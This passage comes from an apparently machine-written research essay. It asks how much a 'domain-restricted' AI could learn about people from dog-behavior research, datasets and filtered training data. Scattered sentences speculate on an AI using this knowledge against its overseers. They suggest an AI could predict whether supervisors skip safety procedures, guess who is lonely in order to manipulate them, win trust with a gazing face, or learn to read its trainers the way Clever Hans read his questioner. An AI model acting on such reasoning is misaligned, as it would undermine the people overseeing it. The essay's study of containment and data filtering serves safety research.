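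A handler's belief could produce a false alert in two ways. First, the handler might slow down or stare near the paper, and the dog might respond as Hans did. According to NORML's *Drug Dogs More Likely To 'False Report' When Their Handlers Believe Contraband* (2011), Oberbauer favored this explanation because dogs are so good at reading subtle cues. Second, the handler might see an alert when the dog has done nothing unusual. Handlers interviewed for *Insights from the field* said that a dog's response can be ambiguous and that they have to judge it from experience. *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* treats both kinds of mistake as real risks.

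Lit and colleagues counted the alerts that handlers reported, so their counts cannot show whether the dogs responded to the handlers' cues or the handlers misread the dogs. Someone who did not know about the paper markers could find out by judging the dogs' behavior from video. Either way, the error starts with a person. The experiment shows that people unintentionally reveal what they believe if the dogs responded to cues, or that people see what they expect if the handlers misread the dogs. An AI could use either fact, but it would need to know which was true to predict what a handler would do without a dog.

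This result has been challenged. A hobby blog, *is your k9 nose work dog working you* (2014), describes a study that Roger Abrantes posted in 2012, in which dogs indicated the target scents regardless of what their handlers believed. The handlers' beliefs seemed to increase false alerts, but not by a statistically significant amount. This is weak evidence against an effect, since a small study can easily miss a real one.

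The dispute matters in court because American police can use a dog's alert to justify a search. In *Cueing and Probable Cause*, Ensminger and Papet (2011) expected the research to bring more challenges from defense lawyers, and stressed that not every claim of an alert justifies a further search.

### Owners who gave nothing away

If people constantly leak what they know and dogs constantly read it, then many pointing experiments may have measured the owner instead of the gesture. Schmidjell, Range and colleagues (2012), in *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?*, tested this with 69 dogs. Each owner sat behind her dog and held its collar while an experimenter briefly pointed at one of two flowerpots. Both pots always held food, but the experimenter told the owners otherwise:

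- One group heard that the food was in the pot she pointed to.
- Another heard that it was in the other pot, and that their dogs should ignore her and use their noses.
- A third group wore blindfolds and earphones.
- For the last group, she did not point, but told each owner which pot held the food.

All the owners were asked not to help. In all three groups that saw a pointing gesture, the dogs followed it more often than chance, and the owners' beliefs made no detectable difference. Dogs that saw no gesture chose at random, even though their owners thought they knew the answer.

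In a second experiment, with 31 other dogs, owners could gesture and give commands. Ten of 16 dogs reliably went to the pot their owner sent them to, but only two of 15 did when the experimenter had first pointed to the other pot. So dogs will use their owners' help when it is obvious, but a stranger's brief gesture can largely override it.

These results are consistent with Pfungst's. Schmidjell and colleagues did not measure what the owners did, so the owners may have given signals that the dogs missed or ignored. The dogs faced away from their owners, while Hans could see his questioner. Hans also had a reason to learn the signal, because he got bread or carrots for correct answers, whereas the dogs found food in whichever pot they chose. The owners knew they must not help, but von Osten did not think he was helping.

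After the experiment, the experimenter asked the owners in how many of the 20 trials their dogs had found the food. Owners who believed that it was in the other pot reported fewer successes than the number of times their dogs had followed the point, so they seem to have counted following it as a mistake. They had apparently believed the false explanation to the end, although their dogs repeatedly ate from the supposedly empty pot. This shows that a plausible briefing and a confident "no, that was wrong" can keep a false belief going. It is hardly proof of gullibility, because the team had taken care to hide the eating by using small, soft pieces of food and talking while the dogs ate.

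Researchers usually treat behavior like this as a nuisance. Schmidjell and colleagues report that Hauser's team discarded about 19 percent of the trials in an earlier pointing study because experimenters pointed for too long, or because owners let go of the dog early or tried to steer it. At 12 of the 20 ManyDogs sites, handlers kept their eyes open while the experimenter hid the food and gave the cue, so they could have passed on what they saw. But the dogs barely beat chance, so anything the handlers revealed helped them very little.

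At more than half the sites, people working from a written protocol skipped a precaution meant to stop them from influencing the result, which is itself unscripted human behavior. They may have misunderstood the instruction or wanted to keep an eye on the dog. An AI could use the line in the methods that reports this to help predict whether its supervisors will follow their own safety procedures.

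### How far the finding carries over

Pfungst's main result should apply well beyond horses, because he reproduced it without a horse. The exact movement will differ, since it changes with posture, but the link between expectation, tension and release will probably be the same. It would apply to a card player waiting for an ace or a teacher waiting for a pupil to reach the right answer.

The signal works only if the questioner concentrates and the observer is close enough to see it. When Pfungst cared little about the outcome, his signal came late or not at all, and Hans tapped too many times. Hans got nothing right beyond about 4.5 meters. Knowing about the signal can also change it. Two of the laboratory subjects knew something of what Pfungst was looking for and grew tense about spoiling the experiment, and his success with one of them fell from 73 percent to 20 percent. Others who knew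 about the signal found the movements very hard to suppress.

Whether an animal responds to a person's signals also depends on the animal. Hans answered about 40 people to some extent, but at first he was reliable only with von Osten and Schillings. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, nine detection dogs found fewer targets with a second handler than with their first, and three would not work for the second at all. An animal's failure to react is therefore poor evidence that a person gave no signal.

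A system that sees only text cannot watch a questioner's head, but it could still learn the general rule from Pfungst's book, which a builder might easily classify as a book about horses. A system with a camera could apply the rule directly. The way Hans learned is a more serious problem for a builder who relies on an AI's ignorance of people. Nobody gave Hans data about humans or meant him to study them. He got a carrot when his answer matched the one his questioner had in mind, and reading the questioner was easier than doing arithmetic. An AI whose trainers reward the answers they expect could also learn to read its trainers instead of solving the problem, even if its training data never mentioned a person.

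Von Osten's tests of Hans were also a failed audit in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, because the examiner was unknowingly supplying the answers he checked. Pfungst solved this by having the examiner ask questions whose answers he did not know. That works for sums, since someone can add up the numbers afterward. It would be much harder with a transit system design, where the only available test is the reviewers' opinion.

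## Owners: questionnaires, speech to dogs and bonding studies

Pfungst needed levers and smoked paper to record the cues people gave unintentionally. Researchers who study pet dogs often collect data from people more directly, by sending owners a questionnaire, recording them talking to a dog or measuring their hormones. They do this even when they are mainly interested in the dog.

### The ManyDogs guardian survey

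Before a dog took the ManyDogs pointing test, its guardian, the project's term for an owner or keeper, filled in an online survey. The answers fill well over half of the 210 columns in the file that Espinosa and colleagues published. Guardians gave their gender and ten-year age band and said whether they lived in a rural, suburban or urban area. They also reported where they got the dog, whether they communicated with it by words, gestures or a clicker, and how often it had taken part in each of 18 activities over the past year, from puppy classes to sheepdog trials. About 81 percent of the guardians were women, and the most common age band was 30 to 39.

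Most of the other answers come from C-BARQ, the Canine Behavioral Assessment and Research Questionnaire, in which owners rate their dog's behavior. Many of its questions describe people as well as dogs. Owners rate how aggressive the dog becomes when someone in the household scolds it, bathes it or takes away its food, and when joggers pass the house or a mail carrier approaches. Even a blank form therefore contains some direct knowledge of humans, because it lists things people routinely do around their pets.

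This version of C-BARQ has about 105 questions, usually with six possible answers, counting "not observed." One guardian's answers could carry up to 105 × log₂ 6, or about 271 bits, nearly 20 times the estimate for all 7,280 choices in the pointing test. The real figure must be much lower, because answers to similar questions tend to agree. A good part of that information is also about the dog rather than the guardian.

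One column records unscripted human behavior, namely whether guardians kept answering questions once they could stop. Only the first eight C-BARQ questions, on trainability, were compulsory. Guardians then saw a message thanking them, telling them they had done enough to take part and offering another 12 to 15 minutes of questions. Of 704 guardians, 512 continued, though not all of them finished, and the completion rate ranged from 24 to 100 percent across the 20 sites. An AI could learn from this that most people who have agreed to a small request will agree to a longer one. But these guardians had volunteered for a study of their dogs, so people in general would probably agree less often.

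### One rating, two subjects

Suppose an owner gives her dog the highest possible score for excitability. The dog may well be excitable. She may also be someone who finds ordinary barking hard to bear, or who likes to pick the end of any scale. The simplest way to write this is

rating = dog + rater + error

If the three parts vary independently, the variance of the ratings is the sum of their variances. Researchers can't separate the parts using a file with one rater per dog, like the ManyDogs file. A second rater would help. If two people rated every dog and their scores correlated at 0.6, about 60 percent of the variance would come from the dog, or from opinions the two raters share, and the other 40 percent from differences between raters and error.

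Researchers can also compare the ratings with a behavioral test. In *Do Owners Know How Impulsive Their Dogs Are?*, Stevens, Mathias and colleagues (2022) asked owners to complete the Dog Impulsivity Assessment Scale and gave the dogs a choice between a smaller reward nearby and a larger one farther away. They measured each dog's self-control by how far it was willing to travel. Stevens reports in *Impulsivity and quantity preference in dogs* that the team ended up with 65 dogs at a university laboratory and 49 at a dog daycare, about half the number it had recruited.

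*Do Owners Know How Impulsive Their Dogs Are?* found no correlation between the distance dogs traveled and either the overall impulsivity rating or any of its three parts. Only one of two earlier studies had found such a link. In the supplement, distance was also unrelated to owners' ratings of obedience and problem behavior.

The owners may still have been right. A correlation must reach about 0.24 to be statistically significant with 65 dogs, and about 0.28 with 49, so a weak link could have gone undetected in either sample. The test may also measure something other than what owners mean by impulsive. For example, a dog that snatches food from the table might still walk a few extra meters for a bigger treat.

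A builder who wants an AI to know nothing about people should find a missing correlation between owners' ratings and dogs' behavior more worrying than a strong one. If the ratings followed the dogs' behavior exactly, they would contain information only about dogs. The less they depend on the dog, the more they can reflect the owner's temperament and expectations, although some of the remaining variation is only noise.

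### Surveys of tens of thousands of dogs

The Dog Aging Project, a long-term study of pet dogs in the United States, relies on owners' reports on a much larger scale. Li, Sexton and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of behavioral characteristics and enrollment year variability in 47,444 dogs*, used a C-BARQ of about 40 questions that owners completed at enrollment. They concede that the scores have "a certain degree of inherent subjectivity" but consider the questionnaire useful for large samples. No researcher met the dogs, so the project needed no animal-care oversight. The University of Washington's ethics board instead classed recruitment as human-subjects research exempt from full review.

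The averages changed with the year in which owners enrolled their dogs. The shares in this table come from dividing the published counts:

| Year of enrollment | Dogs | With health insurance | Puppies | Aggression toward strangers | Attachment or attention-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 27,437 | 18% | 2% | 0.824 | 2.766 |
| 2021 | 5,653 | 22% | 9% | 0.775 | 2.779 |
| 2022 | 10,379 | 27% | 10% | 0.762 | 2.822 |
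| 2023 | 3,975 | 30% | 9% | 0.731 | 2.846 |

Dogs that joined later appear a little friendlier to strangers and a little clingier, but their owners also changed. The share of dogs with insurance, which owners choose to buy, rose by two-thirds in three years, so later participants may have been more cautious or better off, and may have judged their dogs differently. Li and colleagues adjusted for insurance, age, breed type and several other factors, and still found lower scores in later years on a combined measure of trainability, even though the raw trainability average rose slightly, from 2.560 to 2.587. These adjustments could not account for unrecorded differences between owners.

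*Behavioral Factors Influencing Dog-Owner Relationships* (Sckocheva and Pinzone, 2026) used 26,837 responses to the project's follow-up surveys, covering 18,416 dogs, to study the owners' feelings. Owners answered 26 questions from the Monash Dog Owner Relationship Scale about how often they play with the dog and show it affection, how much of a burden they find it, and how close they feel to it.

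Owners aged 35 and over reported less interaction with their dogs and less closeness to them than younger owners did, but also found them less of a burden. Owners with higher incomes felt less close to their dogs. Owners found more aggressive dogs of every size more of a burden, and this link was stronger for medium and large dogs. Sckocheva and Pinzone suggest that the problems people attribute to large dogs may come more from owners' perceptions than from the dogs' behavior.

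These results are direct knowledge of humans, since they describe how attitudes vary with age and income, but they are weak. The sample is so large that tiny differences become statistically significant, and Sckocheva and Pinzone call some of theirs trivial. The same person rated the dog's obedience and her own affection for it, so a contented owner may simply have scored both highly. Sckocheva and Pinzone also found higher relationship scores among owners of more active dogs, whereas an earlier study by a Finnish team led by Miiamaaria Kujala found lower ones.

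Sckocheva and Pinzone also cite a 2016 survey of 1,850 Spanish owners that would interest a manipulator more. In it, people with low life satisfaction tended to report closer bonds with their dogs. Other studies that Sckocheva and Pinzone cite link giving up a pet to money trouble and poor mental health. A system could use such patterns to guess who is lonely or under strain, though it could learn little about any one person who supervises an AI from an average across thousands of pet owners.

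The text of these papers sometimes misreports their data. Li and colleagues write that 74 percent of the dogs were mainly companions, but the yearly counts in their table add up to 95 percent, and the lower figure seems to come from a misprinted total. Sckocheva and Pinzone report in their results that higher earners found dogs slightly more of a burden, but their discussion says in one place that income made no difference and in another that higher earners felt less burdened. The mistake is easy to make because a higher "perceived costs" score means a lighter burden. In these cases, unlike most, an AI would learn more accurate things about people from the numbers than from the prose.

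### How people talk to dogs

Many people speak to dogs in a high, singsong voice, much as they speak to babies. In *Dog-directed speech*, Ben-Aderet, Gallego-Abenza and colleagues (2017) recorded adults speaking in front of pictures of puppies, adult dogs and old dogs. According to a later study, *‘Who’s a good boy?!’*, the speakers used a higher and more varied pitch than in normal speech, whatever the age of the dog. They did so without a dog present, but they knew that the researchers wanted them to address one, so they may have exaggerated their speech more than they would at home.

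Jeannin, Gilbert and colleagues (2017), in *Pet-directed speech draws adult dogs’ attention more efficiently than Adult-directed speech*, recorded nine women speaking to real listeners. The women did not know the study's purpose, and each said the same French sentence, "On va se promener?" ("Shall we go for a stroll?"), to a dog, a baby girl three or four months old and a researcher. The words were scripted but the tone was not, so any difference in pitch came from the women's own habits.

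Jeannin and colleagues measured the average pitch of each recording, the pitch range and the coefficient of variation of pitch (the standard deviation divided by the mean). All three were higher when the women spoke to the dog or the baby than when they spoke to the researcher. The only clear difference between speech to the dog and speech to the baby was that loudness varied more in speech to the baby.

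Both teams then played recordings to dogs, with nearly opposite results. Ben-Aderet and colleagues tested ten puppies and twenty adult dogs, and only the puppies reacted more to the dog-directed voice than to the normal one. Jeannin and colleagues tested 19 puppies and 44 adult dogs. The adults looked toward the loudspeaker for longer when they heard the dog-directed voice, unless it came third in the sequence, while the puppies showed no preference. Several differences in method could explain this. Jeannin's team used recordings of speech to live dogs, had a woman stand by the loudspeaker and measured only where the dogs looked. Ben-Aderet's team left the loudspeaker on its own and combined several measures of response.

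Jeannin and colleagues also report that adult dogs paid more attention to higher-pitched dog-directed speech, with a correlation of 0.37. This was the only significant result among 18 correlations. If the tests were independent, there would be a 60 percent chance of getting at least one significant result by luck. The dogs heard only nine women, so a few appealing voices could have produced the pattern.

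The finding about people is more secure than the one about dogs, because the teams agree on it and disagree about dogs. Jeannin and colleagues mention that speakers also adjust their voices for elderly people and foreigners, so people seem to do this for listeners they think may have trouble understanding. An AI could use this habit to predict how someone will talk to a toddler or a tourist. Conversely, a system with a microphone could guess from a speaker's tone what she thinks of her listener.

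Lesch, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Talking to Dogs*, recorded owners during a stress test and found that the owners' personality and gender affected how they spoke to their dogs. *Domestic dogs (Canis familiaris) recognise meaningful content in monotonous streams* compares dogs' responses to male and female owners, who spoke either in the special voice people use with dogs or in the flat tone of someone reading aloud. Some researchers study speech to dogs partly to learn about people. Filep, Koós-Hutás and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of familiarity and dog's body size*, give two reasons for studying how owners address dogs, one of which is that it may help explain what tone of voice and facial movements do in human communication.

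### Oxytocin

Owners can exaggerate their affection on a questionnaire or in front of a microphone, but they can't easily control the hormones in their urine. One of these is oxytocin, which plays a part in the attachment between mothers and infants. In a 2015 paper in *Science*, Miho Nagasawa and her colleagues proposed a loop in which a dog's gaze raises its owner's oxytocin, the owner becomes more affectionate, and the dog's own oxytocin rises, which leads it to gaze at the owner more. Members of the same group had already linked a dog's gaze to oxytocin in its owner's urine in 2009. Jeannin and colleagues cite the 2015 paper as evidence that owners and dogs both release a good deal of oxytocin after a brief cuddle.

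Cuddling a dog also involves touch and usually talk, so a rise in the owner's hormone level afterwards does not by itself show that gaze caused it. We also cannot tell from a hormone level what a person feels or will do next. The owners' measurements are still direct knowledge of humans, but the idea that people may grow attached to something that looks at them is more useful than the numbers. If this were also true of a face on a screen, an AI with such a face could use it to win people's trust, but evidence from dogs and their owners cannot establish that it is.

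### What anonymity protects

Researchers who share this kind of data usually worry about privacy, or what others can learn about an identifiable person. Espinosa and colleagues replaced the dogs' names with ID numbers and withheld guardians' open-ended answers to protect their anonymity. Some risk probably remains, because the codebook lists each dog's date of birth to the day. Picking out one row among 704 takes log₂ 704, or about 9.5 bits, and birth dates spread evenly over ten years would carry about 11.8 bits. Real birth dates are less evenly spread, and owners of rescue dogs often have to guess, but the file also lists breed and test site. A neighbor who knew these details might well find the dog's row and read the guardian's answers.

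That would breach privacy, yet it would teach an AI almost nothing about people in general. An AI would learn that from patterns across many rows, such as the tendency of older owners to feel less close to their dogs, and deleting the names doesn't remove these patterns. Removing any one dog from Sckocheva and Pinzone's sample would change the average answer to a five-point question by at most about 0.0002 points, if each dog counts once.

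Differential privacy, one of the strictest standards for releasing data, makes the distinction explicit. For any possible result of an analysis, it requires that

P(result with her record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without her record)

and the same with the two sides exchanged, where ε is a small number that the data's keepers choose. The rule ensures that nobody can learn much about one owner from the result, while leaving researchers free to learn about owners as a group. An AI could therefore learn from a perfectly private dataset exactly the sort of thing that the builder of a domain-restricted system wants to keep from it.

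The Dog Aging Project gives its data only to people who complete a request form, so a builder could avoid the data by never submitting one. But the papers based on the project are public, and they describe the general patterns in plain English. Anyone may copy the ManyDogs file, even for commercial use, as long as they credit the source.

The same distinction applies to voices. A recording can identify the woman speaking, but a table of average pitches would describe how she talks to dogs without identifying her. The ManyDogs team withheld open-ended answers as a precaution, which protects guardians' privacy and would also keep information about human behavior from the AI. Those answers could have identified guardians, and they would have shown what ratings cannot, which is how people explain a pet's bad behavior in their own words.

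## Video and brain scans: recordings made for machine analysis

Some researchers now film animals so that a program can search the footage for patterns. Unlike a questionnaire, which records only answers to its questions, a video captures whatever happens in front of the camera. If people appear in the footage, the program may learn about them too, even if no one intended it.

### Dogs and people watching the same films

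In *Through a Dog's Eyes*, Phillips, Gillette and colleagues (2022) trained a program to work out from a dog's brain activity what the dog was watching. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of which parts of the brain are active. Two pet dogs, Bhubo and Daisy, who had learned to lie still in the scanner, watched films, and two human volunteers watched the same films for comparison.

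The team filmed 256 seven-second scenes, about half an hour in all, holding the camera at knee height to imitate a dog's view. The scenes include people hugging, feeding dogs and petting the camera, as well as dogs playing, deer and moving cars. Each dog and volunteer saw all the footage three times, for 90 minutes of scans each. Lab members labeled the films in 1.4-second clips, choosing from 94 labels such as "human," "talking" and "sniffing." The article does not give the share of the film that shows people, though all five compilations include some.

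For each dog and volunteer, the program trained on 80 percent of the scenes and was tested on identifying the rest. The table shows the percentile rank of its typical score among scores from randomly shuffled labels, so a program that had learned nothing would rank at about 50.

| What the program had to tell apart | Volunteer 1 | Volunteer 2 | Bhubo | Daisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, human or car | over 99 | over 99 | 57 | 43 |
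| Talking, eating or sniffing | over 99 | over 99 | 87 | 60 |
| The same three actions, petting or playing | over 99 | over 99 | 88 | 76 |

The program could not determine from the dogs' scans whether they were watching a dog, a person or a car, but it was better at identifying actions. Phillips and colleagues suggest that dogs pay more attention to what is happening than to who is doing it.

The evidence for this is thin. It comes from only two dogs, and the significance test treats 100 random splits of the same scans as separate results. The splits overlap heavily, so the test makes the finding look more certain than it is. The program named the right object 61 percent of the time for both dogs, but comparing that with one in three can mislead because the three objects were not equally common in the test scenes.

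A domain-restricted system is unlikely to learn what people look like from scans of a dog's brain if a program built to detect people in those scans cannot do so. It would learn far more from the films, which show how people walk, embrace and handle animals, and from the labels, which name much of what the people do.

The volunteers' scans contain direct and quite detailed knowledge of humans. Huth, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding the Semantic Content of Natural Movies from Human Brain Activity*, had already identified objects and actions from scans of people watching films. Some dog studies include more people than dogs. Boch, Karl and colleagues (2024), in *Action observation reveals a network with divergent temporal and parietal cortex engagement*, scanned 28 dogs and 40 people, and *Functionally analogous body- and animacy-responsive areas are present in the dog* reports on 15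 dogs and 40 people. An AI could hardly use these scans to predict a supervisor whose brain it cannot scan, but a builder might not expect a collection of dog research to contain scans of more people than dogs.

Many other scanning studies use people as the stimulus. In *Functional MRI in Awake Unrestrained Dogs*, Berns, Brooks and Spivak (2012) showed two dogs hand signals that meant food or no food. In *Awake fMRI reveals a specialized region in dog temporal cortex*, Dilks, Cook and colleagues (2015) showed six dogs films of human faces. Gillette, Phillips and colleagues (2022) used both live actors and films of them in *Using Live and Video Stimuli to Localize Face and Object Processing Regions*. For *Neural Responses of Pet Dogs Witnessing Their Caregiver’s Positive Interactions*, Karl, Sladky and colleagues (2021) scanned dogs as they watched their caregivers being friendly to another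 dog. In all of these studies, as with the photographs of emotional faces, an AI would learn much more about people from the stimulus than from the dog's response.

### Cameras on dogs and cats

For *Who Let The Dogs Out?* (2018), Ehsani, Bagherinezhad and colleagues fitted one dog with a head camera and six motion sensors on her legs, tail and body. They collected 380 clips totaling 24,500 frames, or about 82 minutes at five frames per second. Nobody labeled the frames. Given five frames covering one second, a model predicted how each part of the dog would move over the next second, from eight types of movement. It was right 21.6 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing.

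Ehsani and colleagues do not report how often people appear, but the dog's activities included following and fetching. Their reasoning for the model also involves people. For example, a dog that sees her owner with a bag of treats will probably sit and wait. In one clip, a man starts to throw a ball past the dog, and the model correctly predicts that she will turn right.

Bar, Bakhtiar and colleagues (2024), in *EgoPet*, gathered far more footage by searching TikTok and YouTube for videos from cameras worn by animals. The collection has 84 hours of video, 94 percent of it from cats and dogs. Annotators marked 644 short segments in which the animal paid attention to something, and labeled that thing with one of 17 categories, including "Person," "Ball" and "Food." Bar and colleagues do not say how much of the footage shows people either, and the labels can't be used to work it out, because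 someone who walks past while a cat sniffs a plant would not be labeled.

EgoPet is useful for building robots because a camera on a dog's neck records much the same view as one on a four-legged robot. Bar and colleagues trained models on different collections, then had them predict features of the ground under such a robot. Given eight frames, the model trained on EgoPet had an average error of 0.219, compared with 0.221 for one trained on Ego4D, a collection of 3,670 hours of video centered on human activities. So someone building a robot to walk well could do about as well with the pet videos, which are a small fraction of the size and probably show fewer people, though they still include some people and their homes.

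Some newer collections come with people's opinions about animals. *CREMD* (2026) found its 440 videos of dogs by searching the web with a list of words for each emotion. The words for "angry" include "pit bull" and "bull terrier," and those for "fear" include "rescue" and "shelter." These lists contain direct knowledge of humans, because they show which dogs people expect to be dangerous or frightened. A model trained on the videos might also learn to associate a breed with anger because of the search terms rather than the dogs' behavior.

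### People and dogs recorded together

*InterPet4D* (Peng, Song and colleagues, July 2026) is a dataset about people as much as dogs. The team recorded 23 people with 13 dogs in a space six meters square, using 12 cameras around the edge and a pair of glasses that recorded video and the wearer's voice. People petted the dogs, gave them commands, called them from a distance or played freely. The 6.8 million frames cover only 161 sessions of about a minute each, filmed from many angles. A person takes part in every session, so nearly all of the footage probably shows one.

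Programs then used the video to locate the person's joints, including those in the fingers, and 20 points on the dog. Other programs transcribed the spoken commands, translated them into English and wrote a caption for each sequence. The captions cover only what people said, so nobody has described in words how they stood or moved their hands.

Peng and colleagues trained a model to predict the dog's movements from the person's gestures and voice. The model still learns about human movement, even though it never has to predict what the person will do. Before training on the dogs' responses, the team trained separate networks to compress people's body and hand movements into short codes and reconstruct the movements from those codes. A network can do this well only if it has learned which movements are typical of people. Someone could also use the same data to predict a person's gestures from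 the dog's behavior.

It is unclear how well this knowledge would carry over to other people. Eleven of the 23 people were professional trainers, whose gestures are probably more deliberate than most, and the same dogs appear in both the training and the test data. Everyone gave written consent, and users must agree not to use the data for surveillance or to identify anyone. As with the owners' questionnaires, these terms protect individuals but don't hide how people generally behave.

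### A robot that follows a pointing arm

Research on dogs and pointing has also helped engineers build a robot that interprets people's gestures and speech. Pelgrim, He and colleagues (2024), in *Find it like a dog*, compared five ways of calculating where a person is pointing and measured their accuracy against that of real dogs. He, Tellex and Liu (2026), in *LEGS-POMDP*, then developed a system that combines gestures with spoken requests so that a four-legged robot can find the right object.

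The system draws three lines to the person's wrist, from the eye, the shoulder and the elbow, and averages their directions. It treats the result as the center of a cone and rates each possible location by its angle θ from that center:

likelihood = exp(−θ² / 2σ²)

Here σ sets the width of the cone. An object at an angle of σ gets about 61 percent of the rating of an object straight ahead, and one at twice that angle gets about 14 percent.

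He and colleagues tested the cone on YouRefIt, a collection of 4,221 examples of people pointing at things and naming them. The cone's center was off by 14.4 degrees on average, compared with 17 degrees for the line from the shoulder and 24.4 for the line from the eye, the worst of the four single lines they tried. The eye line's poor result is surprising because, in Tech Briefs' *What can dogs tell us about how robots can locate objects*, He explains the cone by saying that people line up their gaze with what they point to. In simulation, the complete system found the right object 89 percent of the time, but the team tested the real robot only qualitatively.

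Engineers wrote the formula for the robot in Brown University's *What can dogs tell us about how robots can locate objects?* (2026) and tested it on recordings of people. Brown describes the work as incorporating insights from dogs, but the robot did not learn from dogs' choices. The dog laboratory contributed its knowledge of how people point, which is direct knowledge of humans and useful with anyone who can point.

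Measuring where a dog looks can provide the same kind of knowledge. According to Fortune's *Scientists have found the perfect tactic to grab your dogs attention* (2025), researchers fitted dogs with eye-tracking helmets and found that pointing at an object while gazing at it worked better than doing either alone. That fits the ManyDogs team's suspicion that its dogs did poorly partly because the experimenter never looked at the cup. In *Categorizing the Visual Environment and Analyzing the Visual Attention of Dogs* (2023), a trained network outlined the objects in a dog's view so researchers could see which ones it looked at. A recording like this contains both the dog's gaze and what it was looking at, and a builder could keep the gaze data and discard what the dog saw.

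### Animal coordinates or full frames

The same choice exists for movement. Peng and colleagues describe a dog's posture at each instant with 20 points in three dimensions, or 60 numbers. One frame from one of their cameras has 1920 × 1080 pixels with three color values each, or about 6.2 million numbers. A model that receives only the 60 numbers for each instant can learn how a dog sits, turns and runs, but not that the dog is sitting because someone raised a hand.

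Some information about the person remains. Mutual information is symmetric, so if people's gestures help predict a dog's movements, the movements also help predict the gestures. From coordinates alone, an AI might notice that dogs often stop and sit down for no visible reason, and infer a cause outside the data. This would be indirect knowledge of humans, like that in the ManyDogs column of choices.

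Coordinates keep the system ignorant of people only if the builder discards the person's coordinates. Extracting the dog's also takes a tool that can recognize people. Peng and colleagues had to find the human in each picture to discard dog points hidden behind the person's body. But that tool can stay outside the system, which needs only its output.

A model trained on full frames could learn about people in two ways, even if the people aren't labeled. First, information about people may improve its performance on the task. If a dog runs when a man swings his arm, a model can predict the dog's movement better by using the arm's movement. Second, many video models are trained to fill in hidden parts of the video, including any people in them. If a hand is hidden, the model has to predict its position from the rest of the arm.

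### Do models learn about people without labels?

The results from dog and cat video are consistent with this but do not prove it. The ball-throwing clip in Ehsani and colleagues' study is a single example, and the model may not have used the man as a cue at all. The camera was on the dog's head, so the frames might have shown that she was already starting to turn.

The data from Ehsani and colleagues do suggest that a model can learn things that nobody labeled. After training a network to estimate the dog's movements, they gave it a few labeled pictures of each of 397 types of scene and tested whether it could identify new ones. It identified 4.48 percent correctly, compared with about 0.25 percent for guessing, although the dog had never visited many of those places. But they started at least some of their networks from ones already trained on labeled photographs, so the dog video may not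 account for the whole result. The test also measured recognition of places, not knowledge of people.

Bar and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They trained a model on EgoPet without labels, froze it, and trained only a simple final layer to name what the animal was paying attention to. This tests whether the information is already in the model in an easily readable form. Its first answer was right 35.7 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for random guessing among 17 categories. Always naming the most common category would do better than random guessing, but Bar and colleagues do not report by how much.

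This result is inconclusive for three reasons. The published scores combine all 17 categories, so the model might be good at recognizing balls and poor at recognizing people. Recognizing a person is also much easier than predicting what they will do. Finally, the model did not learn only from pets, because it was trained to imitate two older models, one of which had learned from Kinetics, a collection of videos of human actions. A version trained on Kinetics instead of EgoPet was right 35.4 percent of the time. The percentages are consistent with a test of 277 segments, and if that was the test's size, the two models differed by one answer.

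A better experiment would start with an untrained model and no teachers. One copy would learn from the unedited pet videos, and another from the same videos with every person blacked out. Researchers would then test both on human actions that neither had seen, such as reaching for a door handle. The difference between their scores would show how much a model learns about people from footage of animals. Neither Ehsani and colleagues nor Bar and colleagues ran such a comparison. Until someone does, a builder who wants an AI to know nothing about people would be safer assuming that unedited footage teaches it something about every person shown.

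## Filtering: what could be removed and what would be lost

Researchers know more about removing a subject from text than from video, because several teams have trained language models with one subject missing. They remove the subject before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model trains on a broad body of text. Document-level filtering removes whole documents when a rule or classifier flags them. Token-level filtering hides only the flagged words or word pieces and keeps the rest of the document. The choice matters a great deal for a paper about a dog and a pointing hand, because the person and the dog often appear in the same sentence.

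### Removing whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried to build a language model with little knowledge of the biology behind biological weapons but otherwise normal abilities. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns.

Their filter can work in two stages. An existing language model drew up a list of telltale terms, such as "pathogen," from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any training document with at least two of these terms goes to a classifier, a small program the team trained to tell dangerous text from ordinary biology. The classifier can keep a harmless health notice in the training data even though it contains these terms.

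The stricter version did not use the classifier and removed every document flagged by the word list, which was 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage. The milder version used the classifier only in the final stage, where it reduced the share removed to 4.96 percent. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train a model.

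The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On dangerous biology, they did no better than chance when the test did not list possible answers. There was not much to remove, however, because the team stopped improving the unfiltered model once it scored 50 percent on a four-option test of the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning, or training the finished models further on a smaller set of text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Even 10,000 steps is inexpensive, though. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone who already had suitable text could reverse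 the safeguard for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting the text to be the bigger obstacle, because the dataset and tests they used belong to a collection that cost over $200,000 to make. That obstacle would do little to keep human behavior hidden from a system, because text about people is free and everywhere.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone with the abstract of the right paper. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. An engineer who pastes a reviewer's complaints into a request would similarly give a domain-restricted system some of the knowledge its builders had kept out.

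### Hiding single words

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from the training data and tried to keep biology. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and biology is so close to it that an imprecise filter should also reduce what the models know about biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier judged each token by the words on both sides of it, because "virus" may refer to an infection or to a computer program.

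A language model normally learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. Training adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability the model gave it, and mₜ is 1 for every token in ordinary training. Rathi and Radford changed this in two ways:

- Loss masking sets mₜ to 0 for medical tokens. The model still receives the words as context for what follows, but it gets no practice in predicting them.
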